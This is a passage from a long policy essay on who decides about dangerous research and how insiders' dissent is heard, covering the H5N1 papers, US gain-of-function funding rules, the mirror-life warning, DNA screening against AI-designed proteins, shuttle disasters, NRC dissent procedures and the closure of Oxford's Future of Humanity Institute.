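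Supporters of publication argued that H5N1 might evolve naturally to spread between people, and that laboratories could watch for the mutations Fouchier and Kawaoka had found. They also doubted that the findings could be kept secret, since Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September 2011 and many people had read the manuscripts. Opponents replied that few countries with infected poultry could analyse viruses quickly enough to benefit from such monitoring. They argued that an accident or attack with such a virus could kill millions, so even a small increase in its probability mattered more than a modest improvement in monitoring.

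Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both projects, wrote that the benefits outweighed the risks. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson (2026) replies that nobody had weighed them before the experiments, and that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. He writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against this research, but his complaint about timing is fair, because the government commissioned a large study of the risks and benefits only after the controversy. The failure to predict pandemics is a weaker objection, because the papers could help officials judge a virus they had already found even if nobody could predict the next one.

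Board member Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP, complained afterwards that the organisers of the March meeting had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication. The board advised the NIH, which had paid for the work, as Collins (2012), then the NIH's director, acknowledged in his *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. So an agency with an interest in the outcome organised the hearing, though that does not prove the second decision wrong.

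Later events have not settled the argument over publishing the papers. No misuse of them has come to light, but attacks with engineered viruses would be so rare that more than a decade without one is weak evidence about the risk. Health laboratories have since checked viruses from birds and cattle for changes of the kind the papers described, but such monitoring requires a list of changes more than the full method.

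### Controlling the money, 2014–26

American officials then moved the decision from publication to funding. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. The pause stopped about twenty NIH projects, though the agency later let roughly half of them resume. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and assigned a health department committee to review such proposals. *Science* reported in 2019 that this committee had allowed work to resume in both of the H5N1 laboratories. The government had not announced the approvals, and it kept the reviewers' names and reasons private, so outsiders could not judge the quality of the review.

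A broader policy followed in May 2024, covering dual-use research and microbes with enhanced pandemic potential. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, universities had already prepared for it when President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May. The order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Reason (2025) noted in September that the deadlines had passed without new rules. The replacement was dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

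The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. Earlier policies relied on lists of microbes, but this one covers any biological agent. The process has four steps:

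1. The lead scientist certifies in writing whether the project might count as dangerous.
2. If it might, a committee at the university joins the scientist in weighing risks and benefits.
3. A single independent review body for the whole government examines the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides.

A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for more life-science funding for up to five years. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the certificates that report no danger. So if a scientist wrongly certifies a project as safe and the agency misses the error, the certificate has at most a one-in-four chance of being audited that year.

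Publication gets little attention by comparison. The harms that can make research dangerous explicitly include information hazards. A project's approved plan may require the scientists to warn a journal before they submit a paper or to limit what they share. Editors "could consider" stricter review, but they are not required to. The government's power comes from the terms of the grant, which scientists accept before they know their results.

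Some people who wanted tighter rules doubt that these will work as intended. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for more oversight, as saying that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The article reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 would stay halted, and that about half concerned tuberculosis. Those projects may have met the wording of the order, but tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, which makes it an odd main target for a policy against catastrophic outbreaks. The halted projects are a clear loss, even though the earlier evidence that pathogen controls raise the cost of research is weak.

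Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to explain how they would apply the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until the agency sets its own requirements. In late November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for its researchers, still advised them to watch for that guidance. So although the policy had formally replaced the 2024 rules, the review meant to separate acceptable projects from forbidden ones was not yet in normal use.

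Like the rules after Asilomar, the ban applies to federally funded research. A university that takes federal money must report risky work that others pay for, but stopping privately funded research altogether would need a new law. Work done purely on computers is also exempt unless it involves a country or organisation that the government considers a security concern.

### The warning about mirror life

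In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to build. Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages, argued that such a bacterium might escape much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise the usual forms. Viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe.

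Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell herself but gave that work up. Her co-authors included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, as well as specialists in immunology, ecology and security, fields with few representatives at Asilomar.

The group consulted privately first and could have warned only governments and funders, but it decided that open discussion was worth the risk while mirror bacteria were still at least a decade away. Publicity would reach scientists working towards mirror bacteria in good faith and let critics test the biology. It also created an attention hazard, because it showed anyone who wanted a terrible weapon where to look. But a magazine had already suggested in 2010 that mirror cells might kill us all, and building one would require a large, skilled and expensive programme. The case for publicity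 would have been far weaker if a single laboratory could have built one the following year.

Critics have objected mostly that the warning came too early. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of later cybercrime. Others point out that nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so claims about how it would infect people are inferences. They add that it might starve because much of the food in nature comes in the wrong form. According to the report, however, some nutrients have no mirror form, and engineers might give the bacterium ways to use others. Neither side can safely do the experiment that would settle the question. The strongest practical worry is about research on mirror-image molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The group wanted that research to continue,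 but some of it would also help scientists make mirror cells.

Scientists discussed how far research on mirror life should go at three meetings in 2025: at Asilomar in February, on the fiftieth anniversary of the first conference, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June, and in Manchester in September. They broadly opposed making the organism but disagreed about whether research should stop at earlier steps. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. In July 2026 the American policy barred federal funds for creating mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed this in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* as in line with the thinking of many who had signed the warning. Huxiu reported that no government had yet banned the research by law and that scientists disagreed about the funding ban.

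The mirror-life group's public warning became American funding policy in about nineteen months, far faster than the ozone chemists' warning became a treaty. The group had an easier task because no industry was selling mirror bacteria and few scientists had to give anything up.

### A paper with a locked appendix

Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for part of something dangerous. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace this screening to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus, and describe its growth as a series of reactions by companies and government. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, asked whether AI protein design tools could defeat the screening.

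The team, led from Microsoft, used such tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern on a computer, producing more than 70,000 variants. Four screening programs reliably caught natural sequences but missed many of the redesigned ones. Before publishing, the team reported this to the developers and helped them improve the software, much as a security researcher warns a vendor about a flaw. The updated programs caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work.

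Publishing all the variants would have given attackers a list to try, while withholding them entirely would have stopped anyone from checking the result or testing new software. *Science* accepted a compromise that the bird flu authors never had. The public paper describes the approach and the overall results, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. It works as follows:

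- Researchers apply to IBBIS with their identity, employer and intended use. The scheme is meant for people with a legitimate need, such as those who develop or test screening software.
- IBBIS decides, with advice from biosecurity experts, and releases the material in tiers according to its danger.
- Successful applicants sign terms of use that include confidentiality.
- IBBIS can open material to everyone when it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

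A reader of the public paper can check the study's design and whether the conclusions fit the totals. Only an approved applicant can rerun the screening on the original variants, look for mistakes in how the team chose them, or see which ones still get through. Even full access would not show whether the proteins work, because the team did not make them. In a laboratory study using harmless proteins as stand-ins, Ikonomova and colleagues (2025) found that the tools of the time could not reliably disguise a protein while keeping it working. The gap in screening may therefore have been smaller than the computer results suggested.

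IBBIS is less independent than its role implies. One of its staff co-wrote the paper, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to run the scheme. Neither fact suggests it has treated anyone unfairly, but a critic who suspected a flaw in Microsoft's work would have to request the evidence from an organisation with ties to that work. Vetting may also exclude useful outsiders, such as people in other fields who would not think of applying.

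Managed access also does nothing about buyers who go to a supplier that doesn't screen. The executive order of May 2025 asked for new screening rules within 90 days. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking the White House where they were. The rules appeared on 5 November 2026. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The NIH's deadlines fall in July and October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which helped to found IBBIS, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress would have to act to cover other buyers.

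### Four ways to decide

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author alone | Immediate | Deep on the experiment, often thin on security | High: publication brings credit and grants | Nobody can reverse a release |
| The journal | Weeks to months | Strong on the science; editors can ask security experts | Moderate: striking papers bring readers | The author can go to another journal or post the paper online |
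| A government board | Months | Broad, and can include secret intelligence | High if the government funded the work or fears embarrassment | Depends on the rules; the 2026 policy sets out none |
| An independent custodian | Slow to set up, then one decision per applicant | Strong on security, narrower on the science | Depends on who pays for it | A refused applicant can reapply, but has no public body to turn to |

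An author acting alone is the weakest safeguard, because of the unilateralist's curse and because authors gain from publishing. The mirror-life group reduced both problems by deciding together and by including people with little to gain from the technology. Authors can also be too cautious. In 2013 a team in California reported what it believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The team withheld the genetic sequence, which kept most outside experts from checking the claim. When other laboratories were able to study the toxin, they found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise it.

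In 2003 a group of leading journal editors declared that they would sometimes change or reject a paper whose dangers outweighed its benefits. In 2005 the American health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a model of a botulinum attack on the milk supply. The academy met officials, concluded that the paper would help defenders more than attackers, and published it. A journal's refusal now does less to limit a paper's spread than it did in 2012, because biologists often post papers online before review.

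A government board is the only one of the four that can routinely draw on secret intelligence and back its judgement with public money. It is also the most exposed to politics, and policy changes have left laboratories waiting years to learn what they may do. An appeal may settle little. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper back to *Science*. His medical centre challenged the requirement and lost in 2013. In 2015 a higher court set that ruling aside without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

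A custodian cannot replace the other three, because somebody must still decide which parts are dangerous enough to restrict. A custodian would have helped most in the bird flu dispute. With a trusted one, and export rules that allowed for it, the board could have stood by its December advice and still let Indonesian health officials see the details. A better custodian would publish how many applications it refused and why, and let an outside panel hear complaints.

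All four usually act late. By the time a board read the bird flu papers, the laboratories, the reviewers and a conference audience already knew a good deal about the work. Deciding at the grant stage avoids this delay, but reviewers then have to guess what an experiment will find, which can lead to vague rules that cover tuberculosis research as well as pandemic flu research. Scientists and funders could instead agree at that stage on who will judge any unexpected result and who will hear an appeal, before anyone has a finished paper at stake.

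## What allows insiders to disagree, and to be heard?

Editors and review boards can weigh a danger only if somebody tells them about it. The first people to notice a danger often work for the organisation creating it, and they may have good reasons to keep quiet.

### Why people stay silent

Suppose ten engineers know of a fault in their plant, and getting it fixed is worth 5 to each of them. Whoever reports it loses 8, in lost promotion or friendships. A report would leave the group 42 better off overall, but whichever engineer made it would be 3 worse off. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because everyone shares the benefit of the report while the person who makes it bears the whole loss.

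People may stay silent even when speaking would be worthwhile for any one of them. If the price is only 2, each engineer would rather speak than leave the fault in place, but would prefer that somebody else did it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If *n* people each stay silent with the same probability *q*, and none of them can do better by changing their behaviour, then

*q*ⁿ⁻¹ = cost of speaking ÷ benefit of the repair

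With a cost of 2 and a benefit of 5, two engineers both stay silent 16% of the time, and ten engineers all stay silent 36% of the time. Real people do not choose at random like this, but the model shows how telling more people about a danger can make it less likely that anyone reports it.

In *U.S. Academics Have Freer Speech Than We Think*, Burgess (2025) finds that American academics free-ride on colleagues who speak out. He adds that each scholar who speaks makes the next one look less like a troublemaker, so silence also raises the risk for others. His main evidence is a 2024 survey by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns for free speech. The survey covered 6,000 academics at 55 universities (Crable, Jussim and colleagues, 2025, *Censorship in the Sciences*). About 27% said they censored themselves in their publications and 20% in their choice of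 research topics. Only 1.6% said their university had disciplined them for their research, and 2.7% said it had threatened to.

Burgess concludes that many academics overestimate the danger. In FIRE's records for 2023 and 2024, 48 scholars lost a job or a job offer after someone targeted them for their speech, and only 13 of them had tenure. He also argues that bold work does better in the long run. A cautious paper might be sure of 10 citations, while a bold one has an equal chance of 5 or 20 and so averages 12.5. But someone who needs a job next year has little time to publish enough papers to benefit from the higher average.

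Punishment may also be rarer than people fear because most people with risky opinions keep them quiet, which Burgess accepts as part of the explanation. His examples of scholars who prospered by breaking taboos are also famous successes, and similar scholars whose careers ended quietly would be hard to find. Most of his cases concern politics, not technical dangers. An engineer who calls a reactor unsafe usually has no tenure, and may threaten a contract that pays for colleagues' jobs as well as their own.

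### Why colleagues do not back a report

A whistleblower's report may achieve nothing if nobody confirms it. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models this problem mathematically in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where public inquiries have repeatedly found that hospital managers ignored or punished staff who raised concerns. The model has a whistleblower, managers who accept or reject the report, and a group of colleagues. Each colleague can support the report, stay silent, or help build a case against the whistleblower.

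In simplified notation, colleagues support a report only if the problem is more severe than

(*k* + *h* + *d* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ *b*

Here *k* is the trouble of testifying, and *h* is the harm a witness can expect when investigators look at the witness's own conduct. Managers accept the report if at least a share *s* of colleagues support it. If they reject it, a colleague who stayed silent is better off by *d* than one who supported it. If they accept it, a colleague who supported it gets credit of *b* for each unit of severity.

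Suppose *k* is 1, *h* is 3, *d* is 2 and *b* is 1. If managers want half the colleagues to agree, no one supports the report unless the problem's severity is at least 6. If they want 80%, the threshold rises to 12. Giving witnesses immunity for what they reveal about themselves would remove *h* and lower the thresholds to 3 and 9. Ercole recommends such an amnesty, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer to cartel members who confess.

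This formula has no term for protecting the whistleblower from dismissal. Ercole therefore argues that Britain's main reforms could produce more reports without persuading managers to accept more of them. But in the same model, people who are certain their report will be rejected don't make one if reporting has any downside for them. The extra reports would have to come from people who thought theirs might be accepted, so protection might still produce some useful reports.

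The model's result about publication starts with the files that new managers inherit, which may call an earlier report "unsubstantiated" without recording whether anyone investigated it. Suppose staff reports are genuine 80% of the time in a hospital with a good reporting culture and 40% of the time in one with a bad culture. A new manager initially thinks the two cultures are equally likely. If the manager believes that half of all "unsubstantiated" entries followed a real investigation, five such entries lower the estimated chance that the culture is good from 50% to about 19%. The manager then finds the next report less credible, even if nobody investigated the previous five.

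Ercole proposes that every NHS trust, the body that runs a group of hospitals, publish under its own name how it resolved each report and what happened afterwards. If patients later came to harm, readers could see that managers had rejected a real warning. Publication would especially deter colleagues from inventing complaints against a whistleblower, because a written complaint identifies its author, whereas staying silent identifies no one. In the model, anonymous national totals have none of these effects.

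All of this is theory. Ercole did not estimate the quantities from NHS data, and says usable data do not exist. The model fits the scandals that inspired it, but that is a weak test. The model also ignores that managers who must publish every report would probably discourage staff from making formal ones. A trial that introduced publication at some trusts before others could check for this by asking staff privately what they had seen.

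### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued in a telephone conference against launching Challenger the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to seal properly. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least about 12°C, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch without giving the other engineers a vote.

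Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. A presidential commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision had not heard about the engineers' objection.

The engineers also had only a few hours to prepare their case. Their charts focused on flights with damaged rings, one of which had launched in warm weather, so the managers saw no clear link with temperature. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found that rings had been damaged on all four flights at about 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at about 19°C or above. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, testified that he and his colleagues normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove that it was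 not.

Seventeen years later, engineers had more time. NASA (2011) reports that on 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam up to 27 inches long struck its left wing at more than 400 miles an hour. Engineers who saw the strike on film wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. Spaceflight Now recounts three requests for such images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. One early request went to Wayne Hale, a manager with a top secret clearance who knew how to ask the military.

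Senior managers stopped the effort to get images after failing to find anyone with an official requirement for them. The engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the images they needed to show it. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, asked by e-mail whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing, and *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reports that he got no answer. He later drafted a much angrier message but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing seven people.

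Images might not have saved the crew. A study for the accident board found that another shuttle might have reached them if managers had recognised the damage early, but only through a rushed and very risky mission. Taking the images would still have required little effort compared with the possible benefit. Government Executive's *Investigator rips NASA managers for rejecting shuttle images* (2003) reports that a government imagery agency agreed in March 2003 to start taking such images regularly.

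In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised the shuttle's own safety staff, finding that they "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support". It proposed an independent technical authority that would set the engineering requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs, so engineers could take objections to people who would not have to explain a delay.

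NASA adopted a version of this idea, which was tested in 2006 when its chief engineer and head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who led NASA, heard their reasons, overruled them and recorded their dissent. The shuttle returned safely, though that does not prove he was right. Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, he knew about the objection when he decided.

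### Peurifoy's campaign

Robert Peurifoy spent 39 years at Sandia, the American weapons laboratory, and retired as a vice president, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Tribute to Robert L. Peurifoy*. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Sandia engineers burned and crushed weapon parts to see what an accident might do. They found that fire could turn a circuit board from an insulator into a conductor, so electricity might reach parts the designers had meant to isolate. They developed safer electrical systems, but thousands of older weapons stayed in service.

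Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and read the accident reports. He required the safer systems in all new designs. In 1974 he and his superior, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission with their concerns about the older weapons and recommended refitting or retiring many of them. Officials were furious because they could no longer claim ignorance.

The weapons were secret, so the engineers could not ask the public for help. Instead, they took burned circuit boards to meetings, and one participant estimated that more than 5,000 people outside the laboratory saw them between 1975 and 1990. Peurifoy also joined official safety studies and refused to sign the release of new weapons that lacked the safer systems. The first bombs with those systems entered service in 1976, but the military resisted changing the older ones.

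In 1988 Peurifoy helped recruit Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, to lead a review. Moe found the same faults but got little response from officials. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in 1989 and, after a thirty-minute briefing from Peurifoy, took the matter to the energy secretary. In the spring of 1990 *The Washington Post* reported the safety problems, with Peurifoy as an important source. In June the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered one type of missile removed from the bombers kept ready for immediate take-off. That December, a panel of physicists supported the engineers' recommendations.

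Cheney's order came 16 years after the letter. If the older weapons had a 1% chance each year of causing an accidental nuclear explosion (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one over those years would be about 15%. The campaign shows that dissent can work inside a secret programme, but the campaign also needed help from a senator and a newspaper. The easing of the Cold War probably helped too, since commanders had less need to keep armed bombers ready.

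| Case | What dissenters could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Argue with managers and refuse to sign | Reach the officials who made the final decision |
| Columbia | Ask for images through several managers | Order images or make a manager answer |
| Peurifoy | Block some unsafe designs and brief cleared officials for years | Withdraw old weapons or tell the public |

Peurifoy had more power than the shuttle engineers because new weapons needed his signature, which was hard to replace. Even so, by his own account, he got a poor performance rating in 1989, the year he briefed Glenn. He later told the writer Eric Schlosser that he wished he had been braver. He also challenged the case for several later weapons programmes, including the claim that "safety must be improved", in e-mails published by Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019). He evidently judged each claim on its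 evidence and did not support every project that officials justified by safety.

### A formal channel: differing professional opinions

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, gives its staff a formal way to dispute a decision. NRC (2023) describes the current procedure:

1. An employee or contractor normally discusses the disagreement with managers first, and files a written opinion if that fails. The opinion must concern a position the agency has already adopted. For a draft, employees can use a separate process called non-concurrence.
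2. A programme manager screens the opinion and may try to broker an informal settlement, with a target of ten working days after the screening.
3. A panel of NRC experts who are independent of the issue reviews the opinion. The person who filed it helps to choose the panel.
4. The head of the responsible office or region, or a deputy, considers the panel's report and makes the decision. The target for reaching this point is 135 working days.
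5. An employee, but not a contractor, may appeal to the NRC's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The target is another 77 working days.

While a case is open, an internal website lists only its subject, and staff share the documents only with people who need them. The employee may still discuss the case at a public advisory committee meeting, after arranging this with managers. When the case closes, officials decide which records to release, and a weekly report summarises the cases they have made public. Filing an opinion does not affect an employee's right to go to the inspector general or Congress.

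The weakest point is that the person who decides may run the office whose work is in dispute. In October 2008 an employee objected to how the NRC was closing an old safety issue about whether debris from an accident could block the pumps that recirculate a reactor's cooling water. Eric Leeds, who directed the office that regulated reactors, appointed three colleagues to examine the objection (Leeds, 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). He later submitted his views to the senior official who heard the appeal. The appeal was still under way nine months after the employee had filed. Outsiders obtained the papers in 2010 through a freedom of information request.

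The procedure can also be too slow to matter. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test. The licence let the reactor run for ten days with only one generator. The NRC extended this limit, eventually to 62 days, and members of its staff filed formal opposition. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, but the timing alone shows the problem. A review that takes 135 working days, about six months, would end long after those 62 days. Today's rules require managers to act sooner if an opinion points to an immediate danger, but the managers decide whether it does.

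The NRC has examined the programme many times. *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (1992) came from a panel set up in 1990, and the Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* followed a decade later. In 2001 the agency appointed another panel, made up largely of senior managers, to judge how well the process worked. In 2018 it completed a study of reprisals and of whether fear discouraged staff from speaking. The 2023 rules cite that study, staff surveys and comments from past users as reasons for revising the programme.

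The number of reviews suggests that the agency takes complaints seriously, but also that earlier reforms did not end them. An NRC chart shows no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, in an agency with thousands of employees. We cannot tell from these counts how well the agency handles dissent, because staff may have resolved most disputes informally or may have been afraid to file.

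The rules forbid retaliation and send complaints about it to the inspector general. They also let the programme's managers ask how many complaints the inspector general received, investigated and upheld, but only to assess the programme. Publishing those figures every year would let employees compare their fears of retaliation with the record, as Burgess tried to do for academics. The figures would still miss less obvious penalties that are hard to prove, such as dull assignments.

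### When dissent does harm

An organisation cannot stop work whenever somebody objects, because the most pessimistic person would then decide whether it continues. A rule that scientists must agree unanimously to publish has the same problem. If 50 engineers could each block a launch, and each independently misjudged 2% of safe launches as unsafe, they would block about 64% of safe launches. Most organisations therefore let employees object without giving each one a veto.

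A deadline can limit the delay, and so can a rule like the NRC's against raising the same point again without new evidence. The length of a pause should also depend on the consequences of waiting. Postponing Challenger's launch until a warmer day would have been a minor setback compared with losing the shuttle. Withdrawing a nuclear weapon for years is a bigger decision, so officials could reasonably demand stronger evidence for it.

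Some people also create doubt on purpose. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product", after scientists had shown that smoking causes cancer. Calls for more research can have the same effect without any dishonesty, as when TEPCO's managers commissioned another study in 2008 instead of starting work on tsunami defences. Critics should therefore disclose who pays them, show their data and say what result would change their minds. These rules will not expose every bad argument, and a paid critic can still be right. Agreeing on temporary precautions before the argument starts also helps, so that nobody gains simply by prolonging it.

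The third danger is that a dissenter will release something harmful. An employee who knows that a virus or a weapon is badly guarded may also know how to misuse it. Such employees need someone outside their chain of command who can lawfully see the evidence, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee. The organisation can then disclose that experts disagreed, who made the decision and why, while keeping the dangerous details secret.

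Insiders will use these channels only if they expect an answer in time. Peurifoy spent about 15 years on authorised briefings before the newspaper articles appeared. The articles reported that some weapons might be unsafe in a fire. That was enough information for Congress to ask questions, but it was of little use to anyone trying to build a bomb.

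## Who should fund and house research on existential risk?

A research institute depends on its donors and on the university or agency that houses it, much as an engineer who reports a danger depends on an employer. Bostrom, Ord and others wrote much of the theory of existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The institute closed in April 2024 after 19 years, even though its largest donor had given it more money than it managed to spend.

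The fullest account is Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He worked at the institute for almost all of its existence, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

### A three-year project

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with money meant to last three years. It came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who was making a very large gift to Oxford. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Ough (2024) retells an institute legend that Bostrom got his chance because he sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors. Sandberg is most surprised that the institute started at all, because academic funders like a topic to have prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and this one had none of them. Currie made the same complaint about grant panels.

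For the first few years, the group had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom and took on work to pay the bills, including a European Union project on the ethics of human enhancement from 2006 to 2008. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books, but Sandberg concedes that it did a fair amount of this to satisfy grants. Later the insurer Amlin paid £0.9 million for a study of whether insurers that all rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together. Sandberg calls this useful but not a natural fit. The study still examined a shared blind spot, so restricted funding can support relevant research.

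The donors Sandberg counts for 2005–16 gave about £4.2 million, roughly 60% from Martin's school at Oxford. Then Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, granted £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the second grant being more than three times the 2005–16 total. The institute grew to around 40 staff, but much of the money stayed unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, had little capacity to process new appointments and later stopped them.

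Sandberg concludes that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, £3 million can employ ten people for three years or three people for ten. Both fund 30 years of work, but only the second lets a researcher follow a question for a decade. The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone for 28 years when it reported the hole. Sandberg has an interest in this conclusion, since grant recipients prefer money without conditions. A donor who sets no conditions may also not notice that the work has stopped producing anything new. Sandberg's own account of the 2018 grant suggests a limit to his claim, since the grant was both large and flexible but was of little use once the institute could not hire.

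### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His colleagues had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant paid into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it, and they joked about making that amount of work a unit called the Oxford.

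The delays prevented some research on a catastrophe that was already under way. Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 in the first wave, and a donor offered money to extend it to the whole world. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

The faculty has said little in its own defence, and its chair declined to talk to Ough. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research and that people elsewhere in the university would probably continue this work. Bostrom told Ough that the reason he was given was a lack of capacity to manage the institute.

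Ough's reporting shows more clearly what the faculty had to put up with. The institute had outgrown its host and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its staff travelled without risk assessments, used the wrong email system, and once left the faculty paying the monthly bill for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former employee, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When the institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, the request was badly received. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 in a letter that said Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg agrees that they neglected university politics.

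In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded that August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the institute's closure. Cherwell reported in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* that Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once shared the institute's outlook, called its ideology noxious and "eugenics on steroids".

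Closing the institute stopped research on dangers, as suppression would have, but no evidence has emerged that the faculty objected to any particular finding. An institute of medieval history with the same habits might also have been closed. Two comparisons suggest that the closure had more to do with the institute's relationship with the faculty than with its subject. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in a more conventional academic style, was still part of the same faculty when Ough wrote in November 2024. And the institute's largest team, which studied how to govern AI, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and did well as an independent organisation. Both groups had advantages of their own, which weakens the comparisons.

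### Did it need tenure?

The American case for academic freedom relies on tenure, which the institute deliberately did not offer. Sandberg explains that dismissing anyone at Oxford is practically impossible, so the institute hired people on contracts of two or three years and kept those who suited it. He estimates that it offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. The short contracts let the institute take risks on unusual candidates, and he thinks they also discouraged careerists.

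This arrangement produced work that a whole field now uses, so researchers do not need tenure to notice neglected dangers or invent ways to think about them. Job security still matters, however. The institute lasted as long as it did partly because a few senior people stayed for many years, and its short contracts made it easy to close, since the faculty only had to let them run out. Britain ended American-style tenure for new appointments in the late 1980s. The same law protects academics from losing their jobs for questioning received wisdom, but that is little help to someone whose contract expires.

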